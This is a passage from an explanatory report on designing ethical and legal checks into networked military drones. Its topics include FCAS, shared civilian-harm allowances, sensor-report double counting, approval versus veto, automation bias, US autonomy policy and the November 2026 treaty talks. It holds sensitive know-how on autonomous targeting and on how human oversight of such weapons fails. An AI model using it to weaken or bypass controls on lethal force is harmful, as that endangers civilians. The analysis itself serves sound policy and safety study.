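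Dividing the rules between the command post and the drones can leave some rules unchecked. The brigade's staff may assume that Drone 4 will look for people in the street, while the drone's supplier assumes that the command post's harm estimate already covers them. Designers can have the most important rules checked in both places. If each check wrongly passes 5% of the strikes that a rule should stop, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% pass both. If all the mistakes come from a map that both checks use, 5% still pass both. Double checking also blocks more lawful strikes. If each check wrongly blocks 10% of them, independently, the two together block 19%.

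### Europe's Future Combat Air System

The best-documented European attempt to design ethics into such a network is part of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project of France, Germany and Spain. FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, on a website about the project's ethics, calls FCAS a "combat system of systems". A crewed fighter would fly with uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers, and a combat cloud would connect them with each other and with allied forces.

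Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron dropped the FCAS project's fighter in June 2026 after years of disputes between Airbus and the French company Dassault over leadership and intellectual property, as Sprenger reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (2026). The existing FCAS contracts were due to end the same year. In November, UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reported that France and Germany would keep cooperating on the combat cloud, and that Germany planned to decide in the first quarter of 2027 how to get a new fighter. A German official quoted in Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* called the remaining project a "European system of systems".

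France and Germany also agreed on 17 July to define a common standard for fighters, uncrewed combat aircraft and remote carriers. The relevant paragraph of the German Federal Government's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026) calls for an open and modular architecture, shared interfaces and secure exchange of information. It sets no requirements for checks on the use of force. If Maier is right that the architecture of such a network consists mostly of communication standards, this is the time to add such requirements. A future ethical function can check the origin of a report, or the version of a no-strike list, only if the standard requires network members to send that information.

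The ethics work began before the fighter failed. Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020) announced an independent panel, set up with the Fraunhofer research institute FKIE, to propose ethical and legal "guard rails". Its members came from German ministries, universities, foundations and think tanks. On the FCAS Forum website, the panel asked how to ensure that "an automated decision remains a human decision". In FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), Airbus engineers then applied a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI to eight military uses of AI they had chosen from the system.

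"Ethics by design" means building legal and moral requirements into a system from the start. According to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), Thomas Grohs, the chief architect of FCAS at Airbus, told the panel that the system should take decisions only at the lowest possible level, and that more far-reaching ones might belong higher up. Under this principle, Drone 2's software could choose a route around a crane, but it could not choose a target.

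Minor decisions can change the information on which major ones are based. Suppose Drone 1's software shortens its circuit to save fuel, and the drone no longer observes the courtyard behind the flats. The number of visible people falls from twelve to three, and the harm estimate falls too, even though nobody would call the shorter circuit a decision about force. A designer can reduce this danger by making the software mark the courtyard as "unobserved" instead of empty, so that the harm check has to use a cautious figure or stop the strike.

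Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's chief scientist, told the same meeting about a "miniature FCAS", a Fraunhofer project on air support in cities. Engineers combined reconnaissance and combat drones in one cluster and built rules of engagement into the system, an approach they called "compliance by design". The project is close to the lorry mission, but the minutes include no results, and Koch accepted that FCAS would be much more complex.

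Fraunhofer's defence research group argued in a position paper, Fraunhofer VVS (2020), that AI weapons would be acceptable only if builders implemented the rules through a reference architecture, a common plan for how the systems' parts fit together. The group also presents work of this kind under a name not tied to the European programme, *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*. This work aims to prepare for "ethical and legal compliance by design" early in development, and it includes research on resilient communications and on tracing what automated functions did. These aims are sensible, but they leave open which member of a network should enforce which rule.

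Ordinary aviation safety does not settle that question. German certification requires quadruple redundancy in aircraft, according to the panel's minutes, while in 2020 FCAS had no concrete specifications for command and control. Extra computers protect against breakdowns, but not against errors in the data they share. If a clinic is missing from the no-strike list, all four computers that load the list will miss it.

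### Four permitted strikes that break a limit

Suppose the air force sends three more armed drones of Drone 4's type, and each of the four finds a target with 0.7 expected civilian deaths. The function on each drone permits the strike because 0.7 is under the single-strike limit of 1.0, and adding it to the drone's own record of earlier strikes, which is zero, keeps the sum under the mission limit of 2.0. All four drones fire, and the expected deaths total 2.8, which is over the mission limit. An investigator who examined the drones one at a time would find that each had followed its rules.

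A central record that every drone reads before firing only partly solves the problem. If the record shows 0.7 after one strike and two drones read it in the same second, each calculates a new total of 1.4 and fires, but the real total becomes 2.1.

A shared allowance prevents this. The command post starts with a balance of 2.0, and each drone must reserve 0.7 before it fires. The software handles requests one at a time, checking each against the balance and subtracting it in a single step. The first reservation leaves 1.3 and the second leaves 0.6, so the third and fourth requests fail. Two strikes go ahead, with a total of 1.4.

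The allowance goes to whichever drones request it first, even if a more important target appears a minute later. An officer can hold back part of the balance but has to guess how much. If a drone cancels its strike and reports this, the command post can return the 0.7 to the balance. If the drone loses contact after making its reservation, nobody at the command post can tell whether it fired, so the 0.7 has to be counted as spent. Returning it after ten minutes would be unsafe because the drone may already have fired.

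Adding separate estimates also misses harm that only the combination of strikes would cause. Suppose two power lines supply the clinic, and either is enough to run it. Two planned strikes would each cut one line. Each estimate is made as if the other line still works, so it includes no deaths from a power failure. The ledger's total therefore includes none either, even though the two strikes together would cut off the clinic's power. To catch this, the software must estimate the harm of each new strike as if all the strikes already reserved had taken place. That requires a record of what each strike may destroy as well as the number of deaths, and information about how the clinic gets its electricity.

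Drones following different rules can also cause harm together. Drone 2 might use a loudspeaker to tell residents to leave by the south door, because the law requires a warning where circumstances permit. Drone 4 has chosen to fire from the south because that side of the street was empty. Each drone follows its own rule, but together they send the residents towards the missile. A shared plan could prevent this by reserving the southern street for one purpose at a time, but it would work only for conflicts over places and times that a planner had thought to include.

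When contact fails, drones cannot reserve anything from a shared balance. To guarantee the limit of 2.0, the command post has to assign fixed shares beforehand that total no more than 2.0. An equal split gives each of the four drones 0.5, which is too little for any of the 0.7 strikes, although the same limit allowed two of them with a working link. Giving each drone 0.7 would permit all four strikes, but the total would again be 2.8.

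Unequal shares can help. If the commander gives 1.0 each to two drones and nothing to the others, two strikes are possible, but only if those two drones find the targets. Short-range links help more. If jamming splits the four drones into two pairs whose members can still reach each other, each pair can pool its shares into 1.0 and make one strike. The total is then 1.4, as it was with full contact. Pooling is safe only if one drone gives up its share before the other uses it. If the link fails during the transfer, the software has to treat the amount as lost.

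### One report counted twice

Drone 1's detector flags the lorry as a launcher. With one launcher in every 100 lorries and the error rates from the earlier example, the probability that the flag is correct is about 16%. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also flags the lorry, the probability rises to about 78%, because out of 1,000 lorries, about 9.0 launchers and 2.5 harmless lorries would receive both flags.

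The same calculation is shorter with odds. Each flag is 19 times as likely for a launcher as for a harmless lorry, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19. The starting odds are 1 to 99. One flag makes them 19 to 99, and two independent flags make them 361 to 99.

If the second report is a copy of Drone 1's, it adds nothing. Every lorry that Drone 1 wrongly flagged also has a copied flag, so the true probability stays at 16%. A fusion node that treats the copy as new evidence will multiply the odds by 19 again and report 78%. If another headquarters passes on the same report and the node counts it a third time, the figure rises to about 98.6%, above the commander's minimum certainty of 0.90, even though only one sensor has detected anything.

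Recording the origin of each report prevents this error. Drone 1's software gives its observation a unique number, such as D1-417. Any report that draws on the observation must carry the same number, however many people or machines pass it on. The fusion node keeps a list of the numbers it has counted. Once D1-417 is on the list, another report that contains only D1-417 adds nothing to the count, and a report that contains D1-417 and a new observation, D2-88, adds only D2-88. The rule that requires two kinds of sensor can then use the original observations instead of the number of messages.

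Some copying leaves no electronic trace. If Drone 2's operator reads Drone 1's label and enters the same word, the system will give the entry a new number. The command post could withhold the label by sending the operator only the position and asking what is there, but the operator would still know that somebody thought the lorry was worth checking.

Another problem arises when an ally sends a summary, such as "launcher, 78%", without listing the observations behind it. The fusion node cannot determine how much of that figure comes from observations it has not already counted, so it should leave its estimate unchanged and treat the message as a reason to look again. An ally that wants to protect a secret source could give each observation its own permanent code that does not reveal the sensor. The brigade would still have to trust the ally to assign the codes properly.

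Separate observations may still share a cause of error. In *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, Koch and Grohs described a scenario for their Ethical AI Demonstrator in which the mission is to destroy a power relay station in an area where the enemy has SA-22s, which are lorry-mounted air-defence systems. They noted in their slides on finding and identifying the SA-22 that a tarpaulin may cover the weapons and that many civilian lorries and friendly military trucks look similar. Two cameras may both mistake the same tarpaulin for a launcher's cover. If the second camera wrongly flags 60% of the harmless lorries that the first wrongly flagged, instead of 5%, two flags give a probability of only about 23% that the lorry is an SA-22. Sixty pictures from one camera are no better, because the tarpaulin looks the same in all of them.

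Koch recommended Bayesian reasoning to the FCAS panel because it can account for context, such as a building plan. But the odds calculation above is also Bayesian, and it gives 78% for a copied report if a programmer wrongly treats it as independent. Origin records can show that two reports come from one observation. Engineers have to measure separately how often two sensors make the same mistake, and the rate may differ between cities and types of lorry.

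### Outdated maps and rules

At 16:00, volunteers open a first-aid station in a school 60 metres from the lorry. The command post adds it to version 12 of the no-strike list. Drone 4 took off with version 11, so its software finds no protected site within 100 metres of the lorry.

A permit can include the version of the map and rules that the command post used, so that Drone 4's software can hold fire if its own version is different. Each part of the map can also show when somebody last confirmed it. These measures reveal old data but not missing data. If the volunteers told no one about the station, every member of the network would have the same version of the map, without the station on it.

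An update to the constraint set can also leave a gap in the checks while it spreads. Under version 11, the command post checks the distance to protected sites. Version 12 moves this check to the drones, which have better position data. If the command post has changed to version 12 and Drone 4 still has version 11, neither checks the distance, even though each follows the version it has.

Designers can close the gap by treating restrictions and relaxations differently. A member applies a new restriction as soon as it arrives, but keeps an old one until every member has confirmed the change. If an order moves a no-strike zone from one street to the next, both streets are off limits during the changeover. One drone without radio contact can then keep the old street off limits for hours, and a commander may want to stop waiting for that drone's confirmation. This is safe only if the drone cannot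 fire under the old rules, for example because its permits have expired.

### Partners and late arrivals

In November 2026, forces from eight European countries tested how well their command systems worked together during an exercise in France. According to Libertad Digital's *El proyecto LATACC inicia su segunda fase para impulsar el combate terrestre* (2026), the systems combined radar and camera data to detect, classify and track drones and hostile vehicles, and one country's force could act on information from another's. Ruitenberg's *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test* (2026) describes LATACC as one of several European efforts to share tactical data. The project's second phase, which began on 1 December and will run until November 2030, aims to develop "collaborative engagement", which could make one country's weapon depend on another's sensors.

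National rules then become a practical problem. Suppose the ally that flies Drone 3 forbids its forces from supporting an attack with more than 0.5 expected civilian deaths. The brigade estimates 0.7 deaths for a strike on the lorry, and Drone 3's radio reading is the only non-camera evidence. If the fusion node uses the reading, the ally breaks its own rule. If the node leaves it out, the brigade's rule on positive identification forbids the strike.

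The simplest solution is to attach each country's conditions to its data and apply the strictest rule. The coalition can then attack only when every contributing country permits it. This protects civilians well if the rules differ only in strictness, but rules can also conflict. One country may require a loudspeaker warning before any attack near homes, while another forbids its drones from revealing their positions this way. No plan that uses both countries' drones for the warning can satisfy both rules, so the officers have to find another aircraft or give up the strike.

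Two countries with the same limit may still disagree about a strike because they count different deaths. Suppose the strike would damage a water pump. The brigade leaves out the deaths this would cause and estimates 0.7 deaths, while an ally that includes the effects of a week without clean water estimates 1.0. Under a shared limit of 0.8, the brigade could approve the strike but the ally could not, so the partners have to agree on how to count deaths as well as on the limit.

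Secrecy makes such agreements harder. A country could keep its rules on its own computer and answer each proposal with only "yes" or "no", but then the brigade's officers would not know how to change a rejected plan. They could also discover the secret limit by sending a series of proposals. If the limit lies between 0 and 1, seven answers are enough to find it to within 0.01, because each well-chosen proposal halves the remaining range. Restricting the number of proposals would protect the secret but leave fewer chances to find a plan that every partner accepts.

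The FCAS panel's 2020 minutes record that engineers had no official exchange on ethics with France or Spain at that point. John Reyels told the meeting that Germany was more critical of military technology and France was more willing to intervene abroad, although he also saw shared values and a common legal tradition. To write a constraint set, the partners would also have to agree on what counts as a confirmed target and whose order can stop a strike.

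Aircraft may also join after the mission has begun. The command post can admit a newcomer only after checking its identity, software version and rules, and can start it with no allowance. Suppose four drones each hold 0.5 of a total allowance of 2.0 when a fifth arrives. If all four are in contact, the total can be redivided into five shares of 0.4. If one is out of contact, it still holds 0.5, so giving the other four drones 0.4 each would bring the total to 2.1. The command post must instead set aside that 0.5 and divide the remaining 1.5 among the other four, which gives 0.375 each. It must also wait for the three older drones in contact to confirm their smaller shares before it gives one to the newcomer.

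An admission check confirms only what the owner has declared about an aircraft, and the supplier may not have built everything the contract required. Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems researcher in Vienna, asked the FCAS panel how many requirements suppliers in a complex system of systems actually deal with when they are short of money and time. A cautious command post would let a new aircraft only observe until its reports had agreed with those of known sensors for a while. But an aircraft limited to observing is little help if the brigade called for it because the other drones were running out of fuel.

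### Tampering and withholding fire

An enemy may try to change the rules, send a false permit or corrupt the evidence. Arkin's requirement that two people authorise any change to the core rules makes it harder for one dishonest or careless person to weaken them. Digital signatures let a drone's software confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. But a signature doesn't show that a report is accurate, and a captured drone may still hold a valid signature key. An enemy can also deceive a sensor without touching the network, perhaps with only scaffolding poles under a tarpaulin. Koch warned the FCAS panel that carefully made noise can easily mislead AI.

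Designers can make an attack easier to stop than to start by letting any member of the network send a stop message but only the command post issue a permit. An enemy that captured Drone 2 could then use false messages to block strikes but not to authorise them. But repeated false stops would leave the army camp exposed to the launcher and encourage officers to look for a way round the function. The command post could suspend Drone 2's power to stop attacks, but it might then ignore a real warning about children in the street.

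Most of these measures withhold the weapon by default if a report has no origin, a map is too old or an ally's answer does not arrive. This works when the software detects that information is missing, but it does nothing about a recent, properly signed report that wrongly lists the flats as empty. An enemy can also prevent lawful strikes by jamming the radio, so the temptation to issue longer permits and larger shares will be greatest where jamming is common.

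After launch, doing nothing no longer protects people near the lorry. Suppose the missile flies for eight seconds and loses contact after three. If children then come out of the flats, the command post cannot divert it. Engineers could program the missile to steer towards an empty place whenever it loses contact, but planners would have to find that place before launch, and it would have to stay empty for the last five seconds of flight. A crowded district may have no such place, in which case the only safe time to call off the strike is before Drone 4 releases the missile.

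## How much people decide

An ethical function can block a strike without human approval. For strikes that pass its checks, the network's owners must choose how much a person decides before a drone releases a missile.

### Four ways to divide the work

The function may only advise an officer, who studies the pictures, picks the target and gives the order. The software points out facts the officer may have missed, such as the clinic 104 metres away. With a human in the loop, the software proposes a strike and waits for an officer to approve it. With a human on the loop, it notifies an officer of the strike and goes ahead unless the officer stops it. People can also set limits on area, time and target type before take-off and let the drone choose what to attack within those limits.

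| Division of work | What the person must know | When the person needs time | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises | The whole situation, and what the software cannot detect | Before giving the order | No strike |
| Person approves each strike | What the target is, who is nearby, how old the reports are and where they came from | After the request, while its facts are still fresh | No strike |
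| Person can stop a strike | The same facts, and which strike is about to happen | Between the announcement and the release | The strike goes ahead |
| Person sets limits beforehand | How the software recognises targets, and who may enter the area before the limits expire | Before take-off | Strikes go ahead within the limits |

Approval and veto can look alike on a screen, since in both cases the officer sees a picture of the target and has a button to press. But when the officer is busy or looking at another screen, an approval rule delays lawful strikes, whereas a veto rule lets unlawful ones go ahead because the system fires unless someone stops it.

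A veto also works only if the software pauses long enough for an officer to review the strike. Suppose Drone 4's software announces a strike and waits 20 seconds before firing. The picture takes two seconds to reach the command post and a stop message takes one second to return, which leaves the officer 17 seconds. If a full review takes 30 seconds, the officer can only act on a first impression. The software would have to wait 33 seconds to allow a full review, or 63 seconds if another drone announced a strike at the same moment and the officer reviewed that one first.

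An officer who sets limits beforehand may have hours to think, but has to predict what the street will look like later. If there is a 2% chance in any minute that families will come out of the flats, the chance that they come out at some point is about 10% over five minutes and 70% over an hour. Limits for a city street therefore need to expire quickly, and Drone 4 still needs its own last check for people near the lorry. A limit on target type is only as reliable as the software's recognition of that type, which performed worst in the lorry calculations.

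A mission can combine all four. In the lorry example, the commander sets the harm limits before take-off, the software warns about the clinic, an officer approves the permit, and anyone in the network can send a stop message.

### Four requests a minute

Suppose each of the four drones sends the command post one request a minute, and one officer needs 30 seconds to review each request. The officer would need 4 × 30 = 120 seconds to review each minute's requests.

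Four requests arrive each minute and the officer finishes two, so the queue grows by two a minute. After ten minutes, 20 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait another ten minutes for its turn. The brigade's identification rule accepts only sensor readings from the last five minutes. Once the wait exceeds five minutes, the evidence for each request has expired by the time the officer reaches it. Taking the newest request first would solve that problem, but half the requests would never get an answer.

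An officer too overloaded to respond has the same effect as a broken radio link. Unanswered strikes stop if the rule requires the officer's approval, and go ahead if it only lets the officer veto them.

Two officers could supply exactly 120 seconds of attention a minute, but only if requests arrived at perfectly even intervals and neither officer ever paused. Real requests bunch together. If they reach a single officer at random, at an average of one a minute, the officer is busy half the time and a request waits an average of 15 seconds before the review starts. At 1.8 requests a minute, the officer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 135 seconds. Commanders who want quick answers therefore need enough officers that each is often idle. Four requests a minute would require at least three officers, each busy two-thirds of the time. The officers would also need to see one another's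 decisions so that two of them did not approve separate attacks on the same lorry.

Cutting each review to 15 seconds would in theory let one officer keep pace, but the officer would probably skip the slower steps, such as opening Drone 2's picture or checking whether two reports came from the same observation.

Sending the officer fewer requests is better, and the function can do this by first rejecting any strike that breaks a written rule. If it rejects 60% of them, 1.6 requests a minute reach the officer. This gives the officer 48 seconds of work a minute, and requests wait an average of one minute in the queue. The drawback is that people may look less carefully at requests a machine has already passed.

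### What soldiers told Dutch researchers

Campaigners and many states demand "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people understand a weapon's use of force, can influence it and can answer for it. The term has no agreed definition. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, offers one that an engineer can work with. Under this definition, people, not machines, make every moral decision, and they have enough time and information to do so.

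A machine may carry out a moral decision that people made earlier. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship that a crew aimed it at. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship is a less clear case, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat is harder still. Van Diggelen and his co-authors accept that there is no sharp boundary and leave the question to expert judgement.

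Part of their definition is too strict for a drone network, because it rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Almost everything a sensor drone does, including a change in Drone 1's circuit, affects what an officer later decides. A more practical rule would require the software to report such effects.

Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem comes up, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. One of their examples is a drone that watches an area from low altitude. With prior control, people decide before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. With real-time control, the drone flies autonomously until the person watching its pictures notices civilians, takes over, and decides whether a close view is worth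 the intrusion on the civilians' privacy.

The second plan takes much less of the operator's attention, but it fails if the drone does not recognise the civilians. Another variant uses software only to detect morally sensitive situations and refer them to a person, much as an ethical function refers cases it cannot settle. That person may have been thinking about something else and needs time to understand the situation. Van Diggelen and his co-authors compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic, after which the driver is blamed for a fault in the design.

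They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes. They would also restrict where weapons can act autonomously. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire on its own at incoming missiles, uses its autonomous mode only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. By the same reasoning, armed ground robots might be acceptable on an open battlefield but not in a town, and an autonomous strike on a lorry beside a block of flats would be very hard to justify.

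The researchers invited eight soldiers to a virtual-reality laboratory to find out what they thought of such teams. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a fictional peacekeeping mission after an explosion in a block of flats. Each imagined team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots with cameras, heat sensors and microphones. The robots had abilities that the researchers expected real robots to have in about eight years. A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values that mattered to them in the mission.

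Several soldiers said that human control was important but that they did not want to get it by approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers concluded from these remarks that the next design should limit communication between soldiers and robots and keep soldiers aware of each robot's position and activity. These requirements are in tension because a display of what five robots are doing gives soldiers one more thing to watch.

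A simulation with eight people can reveal a problem with a design, but it can't show how common the problem is. The trial recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had, but a soldier may feel in control of a robot that is about to make a mistake. The trial did not measure whether the soldiers made better decisions with fewer approvals.

### Advice that an officer trusts too much

Athena AI, an Australian system, searches images for signs of surrender or injury, for non-combatants and for protected symbols, and alerts the operator when a person or object may not be targeted. It also displays the probability of blast damage and its confidence in each label.

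*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how Athena AI built its product. Bornstein works for Athena AI, so this is partly the company's own account. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone had to make a difficult decision based on limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and specialists in human performance then discussed how software could support the law in those scenarios and what the rules might look like in code. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a table of ethical risks that lists a responsible person and a deadline for each one.

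This process is more careful than those documented for most designs in the literature. But Roberson and colleagues do not report how often the software finds or misses surrendering soldiers. They had made "improved ethical decision making" a measure of the project's success, and independent testing was still under way when they wrote.

The absence of an alert is more dangerous than a false alert, which only delays an attack. An officer used to the warnings may start to treat a screen without one as proof that no protected people are present. Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance on machines automation bias.

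Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed strikes would endanger a protected person whom the command post does not know about. An officer working alone notices 7 of them and misses 3. Now add software whose mistakes are independent of the officer's, and assume that the officer obeys every alert. The average number of missed cases would be:

| | Software finds 8 of 10 | Software finds 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
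| Officer alone, without software | 3 | 3 |
| Officer still checks strikes without an alert | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Officer no longer checks them | 2 | 4 |

With the better software, the officer and the software together do better than the officer alone, even if the officer stops checking altogether. With the weaker software, a careful officer gains a lot from the alerts, but one who relies on them misses more people than without the software. The same product can therefore protect civilians in one unit and endanger them in another, and a buyer cannot tell which will happen from the detector's accuracy alone.

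Accurate software can make officers more likely to approve recommendations without checking them. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and an officer reviews two a minute, a wrong one comes up about once every 100 minutes. It is difficult to stay alert for something that rare, and the officer gets little practice at spotting it. The approval record does little to reveal this, because an officer who approves 99% of recommendations may be working with excellent software or may have stopped checking them.

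One remedy, which Roberson and her co-authors support, is to teach operators when to trust the software, when to check it against other information, and how to read its confidence ratings. The soldiers in the Dutch trial expected to trust a robot only after long experience with it, and to lose that trust quickly if it failed. This suggests that soldiers may trust a new system too little at first and too much later, after months without a visible mistake.

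Another remedy is to show the officer why the software chose a label. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Oßwald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes a simulation in which an operator works with software that detects, recognises and identifies targets. A second program generates an explanation of each classification and shows it to the operator. Airbus commissioned the demonstrator as part of its work on Europe's Future Combat Air System, and former fighter pilots helped with it. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, the goal was to lay foundations for the future certification and ethical approval of the air system. The demonstrator is meant to support discussion of the ethical questions, not to prove that explanations prevent mistakes.

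A common type of explanation colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. If the colour falls on an army signpost next to the lorry, the officer learns that the software based "launcher" on the wrong object. If it falls on the long tubes under the tarpaulin, the explanation is accurate but does not help, because scaffolding poles would produce the same colours. It might even persuade a doubtful officer that the label is right. Reading the explanation also takes time, and ten more seconds per review would raise the load from 120 to 160 seconds a minute.

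Software can also be used to check people's targeting decisions. Some targeting experts have suggested software that compares each proposed target with public maps and flags discrepancies for a person to review, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The officer forms a view first, so there is no machine recommendation to rely on. If the command post's records show a warehouse but a public map shows a school, a person has to review the target again.

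### American policy

In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg's reporters later saw the document, which describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns commanders against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and states that they remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

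A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. But the statement's meaning depends on which decisions count as critical. Releasing the missile at the lorry surely counts, but labelling the lorry "launcher" may not, even though most of the officer's decision rests on that label. The doctrine's word "actions" is just as vague, and could mean moving a camera or firing a weapon.

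The main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could mean approving each strike or setting sensible limits before take-off. According to DoD ManTech, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

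In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new version had become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The memorandum requires an update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but it does not require a person to approve each use of force. It also calls for "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That definition seems to cover both an officer who has time to prevent Drone 4's strike on the lorry and one who watches the strike and then grounds the drone, although only the first could protect the people in the flats from that strike.

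Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. A supplier could still build an ethical function into a drone, but could not keep sole control of it. Anthropic, whose AI tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, had already fallen out with the department over who sets such limits. The company had insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

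Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the update should expand the definition of a weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other machines. Officials still tend to apply the directive to the drone or missile itself. Under the proposed definition, a fusion node and tasking program that together chose the lorry and sent Drone 4 to hit it would count as an autonomous weapon, even if Drone 4 only flew to the position it received. This definition fits a network much better than one based on aircraft. However, it would not cover a system in which an officer approved every strike, even carelessly, because the software would then not be acting without human intervention.

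Rules also need people to apply them. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten systems identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the department's non-binding 2021 principles for responsible AI. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. In February, the Pentagon division that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts.

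Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. Still, those three answers are worrying under a doctrine that replaces approval with monitoring. If nobody tracks how a system performs over months, an officer watching a single strike cannot know that its errors have become more frequent. The armed forces are moving ahead without waiting for the new directive. On 1 October the acting Secretary of the Army ordered faster work on several autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", to be fielded by fiscal year 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig.

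### The treaty talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. At a review conference in Geneva in November, they instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument", Anews reported. The experts will also recommend what legal force it should have, with a binding protocol among the options. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open.

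The Red Cross committee called it a missed opportunity. The committee wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It pointed out that the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Guterres objects on moral as well as practical grounds, and has described lethal autonomous weapons as "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant".

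The committee's proposal would ban a version of Drone 4 that searched the district for enemy soldiers and attacked them. A version that searched for rocket launchers might only be restricted, since it targets an object, as long as its behaviour was predictable. But this second version would also kill the two men in the cab, who may be builders. In a city, then, most of the protection would have to come from the restrictions, such as limits on where and for how long the drone may search.

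One argument against a ban is that nobody can define it well enough. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international talks still have not produced an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that an inspector cannot check a drone for human control the way one can check a shell for a banned chemical, because control depends on the people, the machine and the situation together. They also worry that a vague ban would mainly weaken the countries that obeyed it, and that giving up robots altogether could needlessly expose soldiers to fire.

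Others point to competition with adversaries. Bondar and Mande write that Russia already uses fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learns from every attack, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". The American doctrine similarly cites adversaries' progress. These are the views of researchers and one country's military planners, and the governments that resisted a negotiating mandate in Geneva may have had other reasons too.

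A treaty requiring human approval would be hard to verify, because a change of setting can remove the approval step and the wreckage may not show it. But armies follow many rules that no foreign inspector can check, including the rule of proportionality, because their own lawyers and commanders enforce them. A treaty would give those lawyers a fixed text to cite when someone proposed removing the approval step to save time.

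The argument from competition is weaker against restrictions than against a total ban. Bondar and Mande want the United States to gain experience in its own training areas and exercises, "in environments the United States controls". A treaty that limited autonomous attacks in populated areas could still allow all of that. It would restrict an army only when it wanted to send a drone like Drone 4 into a city with nobody approving its targets, or when jamming had cut off the officer who was supposed to approve them.

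## Testing whether the function works

If nobody approves each target, the weapon's owner has to find out before the mission how well the ethical function works. The owner has to check whether the software applies its rules correctly, whether its inputs are accurate enough, and whether the rules are the right ones. Each check needs its own method, because a test for one kind of fault can miss a serious fault of another kind.

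| Question | Method | A fault it could find | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the software apply its rules correctly? | Formal proof | Two drones spend the same part of the mission limit | The camera misses children at dusk |
| Are the inputs accurate enough? | Simulation and field trials | The camera misses children at dusk | The harm limit leaves out injuries |
| Are the rules the right ones? | Legal and ethical review | The harm limit leaves out injuries | Two drones spend the same part of the mission limit |

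### Proving that the software follows its rules

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that testers try. For a function with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can run all 1,048,576 combinations. A network is harder to check because the order of events also matters.

In the earlier case, two drones' strikes would together break the mission limit. Each drone's software reads the running total and later writes a new one, and these four steps can happen in six orders. In two orders, one drone finishes before the other starts, so the second strike fails the check. In the other four, both drones read the old total, so both fire. If the gap between reading and writing lasts a few milliseconds, testers could fly for months without seeing the fault. A program called a model checker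 tries all six orders and finds the fault immediately.

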